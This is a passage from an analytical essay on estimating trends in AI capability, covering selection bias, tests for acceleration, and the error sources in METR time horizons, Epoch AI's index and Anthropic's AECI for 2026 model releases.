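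The bias is largest when releases come so quickly that little real progress separates them, and it grows with the number of releases compared. If four equally able releases come out together, the highest measured ability among them will be about 0.5 doublings too high on average. Luck with the items that all releases share doesn't contribute, because it can't put one release ahead of another.

If every record were too high by the same proportion, the line would move up without getting steeper. The line becomes too steep when the overstatement grows over time, either because more releases compete for each record or because measurements get noisier. In the five-release example, suppose the first four releases had no rivals, but the last had the highest measurement among four equally capable releases. This would add 0.5 doublings to the last record and shorten the expected doubling time from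 4.3 to 3.9 months.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how hard it is to separate luck from progress. It came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of about five hours. A 4.3-month doubling time would predict about seven and a half hours for the new model. METR measured about 12, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result is compatible with both that doubling time and a much faster one. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because few very long tasks have measured human times. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, one reader noted that the model's 80% horizon lay close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, and another passed on a suggestion that noise had raised the recent 50% estimates. The 80% horizon depends on shorter tasks, which METR has more of, so its closeness to the line is some evidence for luck, though weak because 80% horizons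 have measurement problems of their own.

Analysts can avoid most of the selection bias by choosing releases with a rule that doesn't use the measured scores, such as each developer's largest model at the time. They can also split the item families in half, identify the record-setting releases on one half and estimate their horizons on the other, so that luck on the first half can't inflate the estimates. But each half has fewer items, which makes every horizon less precise.

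Several trend lines can be reasonable even if the rule for choosing models is fixed in advance. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic models' capability scores three times, first with only public models, then with only Opus models, and then with only the largest model family at each date. The third version switches from Opus to the newer Mythos family. dprkay thinks the data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Two of the unreleased models on the graph share dates with public ones and score within 1.6 to 1.7 points of them, which is about three weeks of progress at the graph's rate of 29 points a year. dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add little independent evidence about the trend.

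The set of tested releases can also be incomplete. By May 2026, METR had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it publishes every estimate it can stand behind for a public model, and it attributes the gaps mainly to limited capacity. Such gaps make the slope less precise, but they bias it only if the skipped models tend to fall on one side of the trend. METR prioritises evaluations that inform risk assessments, which probably favours the most capable releases.

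## Can a few releases show that progress is speeding up?

A straight trend line assumes that ability rises at a constant rate. An analyst can test this assumption by comparing the straight line with one that can bend. The bending line always fits at least as well, even if the true rate never changed, so the analyst needs a rule for how much better it must fit to count as evidence of a change. The data are usually sparse, because a developer may have only eight or nine record-setting releases, and any recent speed-up shows in only the last two or three.

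### Testing for a bend

The simplest bend is a line with a breakpoint:

score = a + b × date + c × (time since the breakpoint)

The last term is zero before the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, so progress has sped up if c is above zero. Analysts often report the slope ratio, (b + c)/b.

Another term can allow for a jump, which raises all later scores by the same amount, whereas a steeper slope raises them by more each month. If only one release follows the breakpoint, we can't distinguish a jump from a steeper slope, because a trend line with either one can pass exactly through that release's score.

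A smooth curve, such as a quadratic, can model acceleration without a breakpoint. The quadratic adds a term in the date squared, so its slope changes at a constant rate. Because that acceleration never stops, a quadratic is risky for long forecasts.

One way to choose between the straight line and a bend is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each extra quantity that a curve has to estimate. For n releases and k estimated quantities,

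BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

where S is the sum of the squared distances from the curve. The curve with the lowest BIC wins. With few releases, this is a much more lenient rule than a significance test. The table compares the two for a bend at a date fixed in advance, assuming independent, normally distributed scatter:

| Releases | Fall in S that BIC requires | Fall in S that a 5% test requires | How often BIC prefers a bend when the trend is straight |
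|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 23% | 57% | 28% |
| 20 | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| 50 | 7.5% | 7.9% | 6% |

A bend that BIC prefers in a record of eight releases is therefore only weak evidence of a speed-up.

The analyst can also use held-out prediction, fitting each curve to the earlier releases and measuring its error on the later ones. A curve that bent to fit lucky scores will tend to predict the later scores poorly. This test resembles real forecasting, but with ten releases in total, the first predictions may rest on only four or five.

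### Breakpoints chosen after seeing the data

The 5% test above works only if the analyst fixed the breakpoint without looking at the scores, for example at the release date of the first reasoning model. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the best one is more likely to find a bend by chance.

The effect of searching for a breakpoint is easiest to calculate for a long record with no trend, where the question is whether the average level changed. At a date fixed in advance, the change must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the analyst searches the middle 70% of dates, the threshold rises to about 2.95, which corresponds to an ordinary p-value of about 0.003. Keeping the threshold at 1.96 would produce a false alarm in roughly a third of records with no change. Searching for a bend in a rising line also raises the threshold, but by less, because neighbouring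 breakpoints give nearly the same fit.

A version of the bootstrap can find the right threshold for any particular set of releases:

1. Fit a straight line to the real scores and measure the scatter around it.
2. Keep the real release dates, and invent scores by adding random scatter of that size to the line.
3. Search the invented scores for the best breakpoint, exactly as in the real analysis, and record how much the bend improves the fit.
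4. Repeat several thousand times. The real bend is significant at the 5% level if it improves the fit more than 95% of the invented ones do.

The analyst has to treat the invented records exactly as they treated the real one. If they kept only record-setting releases or dropped an awkward early one, step 3 has to include that choice.

### Epoch AI's evidence for a speed-up

Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 to get a longer baseline, but it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, which makes the size of the speed-up uncertain too.

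A more thorough test followed in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight trend shapes to each of four measures of ability:

| Trend shape | What it allows |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant rate |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest | A jump and a change of slope |
| A line with at most one breakpoint, if BIC prefers it | A change of rate at one date |
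| A line with a logarithmic term | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | Acceleration that depends on an estimated power |
| Exponential | A rate that grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | Infinite ability at a finite date |

The measures are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted all eight shapes to a short early record and measured how well each predicted the later scores. It then repeated the process, adding one observation each time. The main comparison used prediction errors over the following six months, a period Epoch AI had chosen beforehand.

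The first three measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across these measures. The reasoning line started with a one-off jump and was about two to three times as steep as the non-reasoning line.

This is better evidence than a good fit to past scores, since a shape that followed chance variation would have predicted poorly. But Epoch AI could separate reasoning models from the rest only because it already knew that such models had appeared and done well, so a forecaster in early 2024 could not have included that shape. Epoch AI also notes that several accelerating curves did well on each measure, so the results don't establish a precise growth rate. They also don't isolate the cause, because developers started using more computing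 power at answer time and more reinforcement learning in the same few months.

Epoch AI also checked how much the ranking of the shapes depended on individual observations. It dropped single releases, or blocks covering 10% of the data in the daily versions, and counted a shape among the best if it outperformed the top-ranked shape in at least 5% of these trials. This shows which shapes are nearly as good as the top-ranked one, but Epoch AI calls it an approximate technique, not a formal test.

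Epoch AI reached much the same broad conclusion whether it used record-setting releases, the main numbered releases from three developers, or either of two daily versions of the record. In one daily version, straight lines connect successive records, so a busier release schedule doesn't look like faster progress.

WeirdML V2 was the exception: a single straight line predicted its scores best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which may be too little to reveal a change. The straight-line fit is therefore weak evidence that progress on these problems stayed constant. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover programming and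 mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Four curves through METR's results

Moss's reanalysis of METR's results, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, seems to conflict with this. Moss fitted four trends in ability: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic, a power law, and an S-shaped curve that levels off. Moss then compared them by estimating the log-probability each would give to results left out of the fit. The totals differed by at most about six points, and the four trends were almost equally well calibrated.

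Their forecasts differ enormously. These are the average dates at which the 50% time horizon reaches two milestones, with 95% credible intervals:

| Trend in ability | One working month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
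| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The S-shaped curve almost never reaches either milestone. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the prior for that date.

The second milestone is 1,500 times as long as the first, or 10.6 doublings away. At a steady 4.3 months per doubling, the straight line takes 3.8 years to go from the first to the second. The quadratic takes only 2.1 years because its doublings keep getting faster. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were the right one, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

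A small invented example shows how curves can agree so well on the past and so badly on the future. Suppose two years of releases lie near a straight line with a 4.3-month doubling time. A slightly accelerating curve can stay within 0.2 doublings of that line throughout the two years, which is less than the scatter of 0.27 in the earlier five-release example. After the last release, the two separate:

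| Time since the last release | Curve's lead over the line, in doublings | Ratio of the time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 years | 10.7 | about 1,700 |

The results of Epoch AI and Moss can therefore both be right. Epoch AI asked whether the rate had changed since 2023 and tested predictions over six months, while Moss asked which curve would hold for years to come. If growth sped up once in 2024 and then continued at the new rate, Epoch AI would find a speed-up, and a straight line would still fit the later releases well. Moss's main analysis uses METR's Time Horizon 1.1 results, which begin roughly where Moss sees the bend. When Moss added METR's older results, models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well, but Moss didn't try a line with a breakpoint.

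Moss's comparison may also be too weak to rule out a curved trend. If it left out one result at a time, as this method usually does, the other results from the same release would still have largely determined its estimated ability, so the shape of the trend would hardly have affected the prediction. Leaving out all results from the newest releases would be a harder test and more relevant to forecasting.

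### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic faced the problem of a single unusual release in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) introduces the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks link the internal and public results, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

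To measure the trend, Anthropic takes each model's best-scoring configuration and keeps only the models that set a new record among its own models. It then splits this series at a breakpoint, fits a line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic tried the breakpoint at each of the three record-setting models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The lowest was at Claude Opus 4.5, where the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and the highest was at Claude Opus 4.6, where it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

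Most of this range can come from the position of the breakpoint. According to Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a line through eight releases up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview lies 5.8 points above it. Suppose that all the earlier releases lay exactly on this line, and draw the later segment straight from the breakpoint to Mythos Preview:

| Breakpoint | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
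|---|---|---|
| 2 months before Mythos Preview | 48 | 3.6 |
| 4.5 months before | 29 | 2.1 |
| 12 months before | 19 | 1.4 |

Each ratio describes the same 5.8-point gap. The first two rows match the positions of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, and their ratios are fairly close to Anthropic's. The highest ratio depends on two releases only two months apart, and dividing by such a short time magnifies errors in the scores. In a later fit, Mythos Preview's confidence interval ran from 156.2 to 162.8, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. If both releases had independent errors of that size, the slope between them would have a standard error of about 14 points a year, as large as the historical slope.

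To check its result, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and it reports that the ratio stayed relatively stable. It also refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then. This is a good test for false alarms, because a method that found a break at every release would be useless. Anthropic explains the purpose of this check in the card's account of the trajectory but doesn't give the result there. It is most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable set could make Mythos Preview's lead look larger or smaller. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to measure the model precisely.

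Anthropic concluded that its trend had bent upwards but that AI-driven research had not doubled its pace, which is the question in its safety policy. It gave four reasons:

- Staff who worked on the identifiable advances said they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The slope reflects help from earlier models, since Mythos Preview could not have contributed to its own development in this way.
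- In a survey, technical staff put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold on average. Anthropic estimates that this would less than double overall progress, because research also needs computing power.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own shrank on closer inspection.

Anthropic calls the interviews its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly. None of the four reasons bears on whether the slope changed. A developer could find a clear bend in the trend and still not know whether AI, larger models or a human discovery caused it.

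### A jump or a faster rate?

Mythos Preview alone was not enough to distinguish a lasting speed-up from a one-off jump, but later releases provided the evidence. If the steeper slope had lasted, each new record would have been further above the old trend line than the one before, whereas after a one-off jump, new records would have stayed a constant distance above it.

Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend line. In May, Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 at 155.5 using just 11 evaluations, against 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview on the same set. Neither Opus model changed the slope ratio, because Anthropic calculates it only from models that set a new record. A release can therefore raise the ratio by setting a record, but one that stays on the old trend has no effect on it.

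The next record came in June. Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 161.3, with a 95% interval from 157.3 to 165.4, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. That is a gain of 2.4 points in about two months. The possible slopes imply these gains:

| Slope, points a year | Expected gain in two months | Implied score for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6 (the old line) | 2.3 | 161.2 |
| 28.8 (breakpoint at Opus 4.5) | 4.8 | 163.7 |
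| 67.4 (breakpoint at Opus 4.6) | 11.2 | 170.1 |

The observed gain fits the old slope almost exactly. The interval for Mythos 5 excludes the steepest of the three slopes but not the middle one, so we couldn't tell from this release alone whether the rate had doubled.

In July, Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3, statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. It was the first Opus model above the old trend. This matters because the record includes both families, and a switch to Mythos, the larger one, can produce a jump even if neither family is improving any faster. The on-trend scores of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 supported that explanation. Opus 5 showed that the gain was no longer confined to the larger family, and Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive".

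By September, Anthropic had settled on a one-time jump as the explanation. It put Mythos 5.1 at 162.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.0. Refitting the index had lowered Mythos 5 from 161.3 to 159.5, equal to about seven weeks of progress at the old rate. As with the ECI, scores from different fits shouldn't be mixed, so it is safer to compare models within a single fit. Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points over Mythos Preview in the June fit, and Mythos 5.1 gained 2.5 over Mythos 5 in the September fit. These gains total 4.9 points in about five months. The old slope predicts 5.7 points over that period, and the slope of 28.8 predicts 12.

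These scores fit a one-time jump better than a lasting doubling of the rate, though the intervals are too wide to rule out a smaller lasting increase. A jump of 5.8 points equals about five months of progress at the old rate, whereas a doubled rate would add an extra year of progress every year.

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, could be consistent with this. Suppose releases are spread evenly over a year, with a 5.8-point jump halfway through. A straight line fitted to their scores would have a slope of about 22 points a year instead of 13.6, a ratio of 1.6, even though the underlying rate never changed. If METR's scores behave like the AECI, a jump alone could produce a ratio within METR's interval. There could also have been both a jump and an acceleration, as in dprkay's version of METR's graph, where the slope steepens after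 a jump at Mythos.

### When an index stays steady

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment. This is again a single high score, and results from later releases are needed to tell whether it was a jump or the start of a steeper trend.

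The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links self-improvement to a faster launch schedule. The two accounts are compatible, because AI assistance may be offsetting the growing difficulty of research and keeping the rate steady when it might otherwise have fallen. Anthropic described its own position similarly in September. A faster launch schedule also doesn't imply faster progress, since the slope stays the same if a developer releases models twice as often and each improves half as much.

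A steady index can also miss faster progress in the abilities that matter most. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do automated research and development, and had an internal system, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that this model was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress, but had made a much bigger gain on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi guesses that the AECI understates the model because Anthropic didn't give it a full range of general skills. If so, an average over many benchmarks could stay on trend while research ability rose much faster. A trend line through public releases would also leave out such a model.

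### Dismissing a real change

Sticking to the old trend until the evidence against it is overwhelming helps an analyst avoid false alarms but makes it easy to miss a real change, as Cotra did in a forecast on 14 January 2026. Cotra's median prediction for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 would bring this to somewhat under 20 hours. Recent growth looked faster, but it wasn't clear whether the trend had really changed, so Cotra raised the forecast only slightly. Over the 13 months from Opus 4.5's release to the end of 2026, the doubling times that METR's data suggested lead to very different results:

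| Doubling time | Releases it describes | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 18 hours |
| 5.4 months | 2023 to 2025, old tasks | 27 hours |
| 4.3 months | 2023 to 2025, new tasks | 41 hours |
| 3 months | 2025 only | 101 hours |

By 5 March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low, partly because of Opus 4.6's noisy 12-hour estimate but more because of its results on individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside the suite, AI agents had completed some very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. Cotra reasoned that after ten more months of progress, AI agents were unlikely to still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. Cotra's new guess was more than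 100 hours for software tasks like those in METR's suite.

The January forecast gave too much weight to the absence of clear evidence for a bend. A short, noisy record will often fail to show a speed-up that has happened, so a non-significant bend is a poor reason to favour the older, slower rate. Cotra could instead have assigned a probability to each plausible doubling time and combined the resulting forecasts. With equal weights on the four rates in the table, the chance of exceeding 40 hours would have been about 50%, compared with 20% in the January forecast.

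## What do the published error bars leave out?

The doubling times behind Cotra's forecast are all calculated from METR's time horizons, and METR's confidence intervals cover only the random variation in which tasks and runs were used. They leave out errors from the human completion times, the choice of curve and the testing software, because these stay the same in every bootstrap resample.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. Moss therefore argues that even a tenfold overstatement of METR's 80% horizons would shift forecasts by only about a year. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, tenfold growth takes about 14 months. An error that grows with ability is worse because it changes the doubling time.

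### Whose time counts as human time?

Many choices about how to measure human task times affect all releases about equally. METR uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. Switching to an ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer, according to METR's January 2026 note. Timing top engineers, such as those who work for AI developers, would shorten the times. As long as METR applies the same rule to short and long tasks, either change would mostly multiply every horizon by the same factor.

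METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. An analyst could instead treat someone who gave up after five hours as evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. ErnestScribbler did this and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. Even if the oldest release had the smallest increase and the newest had the largest, total growth over the record would rise by only 0.2 doublings, so the doubling time would hardly change.

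Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias that might change the slope and that ErnestScribbler could not test. Their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than if the people timed on short tasks had done them, so the newest releases' horizons would be underestimated. Suppose the people timed on eight-hour tasks work twice as fast as those timed on four-minute tasks. When the measured horizon grows from four minutes to eight hours, the true growth would then be 7.9 doublings instead of 6.9, and the true doubling time would be 13% shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

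### Why the newest intervals are so wide

The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate covers almost 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months. Cotra attributes the width to saturation. Opus 4.6 succeeds at most of METR's tasks, and the suite has few very long ones and none longer than 30 hours.

To find where a logistic curve crosses 50%, an analyst needs tasks on both sides of the crossing. For Opus 4.6, nearly all the tasks are on the short side, where a shallow curve that crosses late looks much like a steep curve that crosses early. Suppose a release succeeds on 75% of two-hour tasks. Here are three curves that agree on this:

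| Slope | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 2 hours | Success at 8 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% | 75% | 50% | 8 hours |
| 0.6 | 91% | 75% | 57% | 12 hours |
| 0.4 | 87% | 75% | 63% | 31 hours |

METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6. To distinguish that curve from those in adjacent rows using the long tasks, METR would have to measure success at eight hours to within a few percentage points. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If a release either always or never succeeds at each of them, the standard error of its average success is about 9 points, which is larger than the gap between adjacent rows. The short tasks help estimate the slope, but only if the same curve holds for tasks lasting from seconds to days.

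The table also shows why the interval is lopsided. Equal steps in the slope move the horizon from 8 hours to 12 and then to 31. Likewise, the interval for Opus 4.6 extends by a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and 5.5 above it. Its upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so the curve has no data there.

Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. The bootstrap measures the uncertainty from having few long tasks fairly well. But a saturated suite also makes the newest models' horizon estimates very sensitive to assumptions that the bootstrap holds fixed.

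### Choices about the curve and the tasks

One such assumption was the penalty on steep slopes, which METR removed in March 2026. In the table above, a shallower slope lengthens the horizon because the curves pivot around tasks much shorter than the horizon. For a weak release, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the curve pivots above it and a shallower slope shortens it. According to METR's March note, the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of weak releases and raised those of strong ones. It therefore made progress look slightly too fast. The correction of up to 20% for recent releases amounts to at most six weeks of progress at a 4.3-month doubling time.

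The note describes another distortion that remains in the current fit. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success is penalised ten times as heavily as one where it predicts 50%, so these failures flatten the whole curve, making its predictions less confident. To measure the effect, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. This strictly improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

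METR then tried about ten other ways to estimate horizons from the same results. Some reduce how much easy tasks distort the estimates, for example by assuming that no AI model succeeds more than 99.5% of the time. Others give all releases the same slope or don't fit a curve. Reasonable methods gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most were below the published figure. Estimates for other releases generally varied less.

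METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. The method with a shared slope predicted best. It also gives one of the lower estimates for the newest release, Opus 4.6, at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours.

The choice of tasks mattered even more for Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks. Removing them generally changes other releases' horizons by 5% to 10%. The machine-learning tasks behind the drop come from a set of five called RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. If the scores are genuine, as METR thinks, the larger figure isn't wrong, but much of it depends on one narrow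 kind of task.

### Noise in the human times

The human times are imprecise. METR studied tasks that several people had completed and found that about 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length. Researchers' estimates were less accurate, with 80% within a factor of four. Most of the longest tasks have only researchers' estimates.

This noise tends to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Suppose true task lengths centre on one hour, with about two thirds between 13 minutes and four and a half hours, and researchers estimate them with METR's typical error. Tasks estimated at 16 hours would then have a true length of about 6.4 hours on average. Some tasks do take 16 hours, but many more are shorter and could get a 16-hour estimate by mistake. A release that solves tasks with these estimates therefore tends to get credit for solving longer tasks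 than it did.

Nobody can remove the noise and refit the curve, because the true lengths are unknown. METR therefore used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which adds more noise and works backwards:

1. Estimate how much noise the human times already contain. METR used a standard deviation of 1.05 on the logarithm of an estimated time. For a time based on n successful human attempts, it used 0.78/√n.
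2. Add random noise with λ times the existing variance, so that the total is 1 + λ times the original.
3. Refit the horizon to 200 datasets made this way, and repeat for several values of λ.
4. Fit a curve to the results. METR assumed that the horizon is multiplied by e^(bλ), where b is a number estimated from the simulations.
5. Set λ to −1, which corresponds to a total variance of zero, and read off the horizon.

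For Opus 4.6, the correction lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, which implies that b is about 0.45. Doubling the variance of the noise would therefore lengthen the horizon by about 56% on average. The correction divides by the same factor, which shortens the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. This last step is the weakest because METR has no data for any λ below zero and has to rely on the curve. In individual simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes lengthened the horizon by 150%.

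METR combined the correction with several of its other curves. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats an AI's failure at a task like a death:

| Curve | Corrected horizon, all tasks | Change from correction | Corrected horizon, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each release (current method) | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 5 h 20 min |
| Shared slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 5 h 36 min |
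| Success limited to 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 5 h 13 min |

The curves agree much better after the correction, which suggests they disagreed partly because of how each one handles noisy times. METR also ran a cruder check that needs no extrapolation, capping every task at eight hours. This lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated times can't explain the long horizons.

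METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside their intervals, which is true of most choices taken one at a time. But nearly all of these errors inflate the estimate for Opus 4.6, so they can add up. The last column shows the results of making two changes to each curve, and two of its four figures are just under 5.3 hours, the lower end of the published interval. As a single estimate for this release, 7 or 8 hours is better than 12.

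The noise also affects the slope. METR found that it made little difference to the 50% horizons of releases before Opus 4.5. Suppose the true doubling time is 4.5 months, and an error of this size lengthens only the newest release's horizon. Measured from the first release to the last, the apparent doubling time depends on how much history the record covers:

| Length of record | Apparent doubling time |
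|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.2 months |
| 1 year | 3.6 months |
| 6 months | 3.0 months |

The latest horizons could therefore be seriously wrong even though ErnestScribbler found that doubling times are robust. Over several years such an error is small compared with the growth, but over a few months it can look like a speed-up. METR made a similar distinction in its January note. Its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length would hardly affect the long-run doubling time. But one of its researchers pointed out that if METR has systematically misjudged the longest tasks, it could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025.

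### Where longer tasks are barely harder for AI

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results. They kept a single slope for all releases but let difficulty follow a flexible curve:

log-odds of success = αᵣ − βθᵢ

θᵢ = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family effect + task effect

αᵣ is the ability of the release, θᵢ is the difficulty of the task and tᵢ is its human time. In METR's version f is a straight line and the two random effects are absent. Nguyen and Fithian make f a monotone spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces that can change its steepness but never goes down.

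They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from a fit to the other four. Two scores measure the overall quality of the predictions, and two measure how well the 50% and 80% horizons are placed. The 50% score counts failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones, so a badly placed horizon raises it. Each score has three versions, which weight large and small families differently. The spline beat the straight line on all 12 versions, both in the full statistical model and in a simpler one without random effects. For most individual releases, however, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

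The fitted curve is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat and small gains in ability produce large gains in the horizon. If difficulty rose only a fifth as fast there as elsewhere, an improvement that lengthens a 60-minute horizon to 90 minutes would lengthen a 3-minute horizon to about 23 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. This is a measured example of Lewis's objection that equal steps on a capability scale need not be equal improvements.

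For the strongest releases, the spline and the straight line nearly coincide, so the correction barely changes the uncertainty about Opus 4.6. It mainly affects releases from around the time of GPT-4.

METR's chart can still be a good record of how ability has grown, even where a label such as "10 minutes" is inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability αᵣ, rescaled to match the chart, account for 99.6% of the variation in METR's log horizons. METR's published numbers are closer to these rescaled estimates than to Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons. A straight line still estimates ability well because the flat stretch covers only part of the suite, and a release's ability depends on its results on every task.

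Nobody knows whether the curve stays straight beyond the longest tasks, and Cotra gives a reason to doubt it. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but a months-long project can usually be split into smaller pieces, and splitting it may even help. If most very long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can handle 80-hour tasks and manage the handovers might make progress on projects of any length. Difficulty would then barely rise with human time, and a modest gain in ability would raise horizons sharply. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a project cleanly can itself be a long task.

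### When the test conditions change

Evaluators rarely test a 2026 release in exactly the way they tested a 2023 one. When METR switched from Vivaria to Inspect, the five models that it ran on the old tasks with both programs had these 50% horizons, in minutes:

| Release | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
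| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 31-fold with Vivaria and 45-fold with Inspect, and the doubling time is about 9% shorter with Inspect. Someone who tested one release with each program could get from 29-fold to 48-fold growth. Chance differences between runs explain some of this. But Vivaria significantly helped only GPT-4o and o3, so no single conversion factor could correct for the change.

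Token budgets are more likely to change the slope. A token is a short piece of text, and evaluators limit how many an AI can produce on each attempt. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising these limits changes both measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. In AISI's cybersecurity and software tests, the fewest tokens with which any agent solved a task tended to rise with the time the task takes a human. For example, the cyber task "The Last Ones" takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could solve it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

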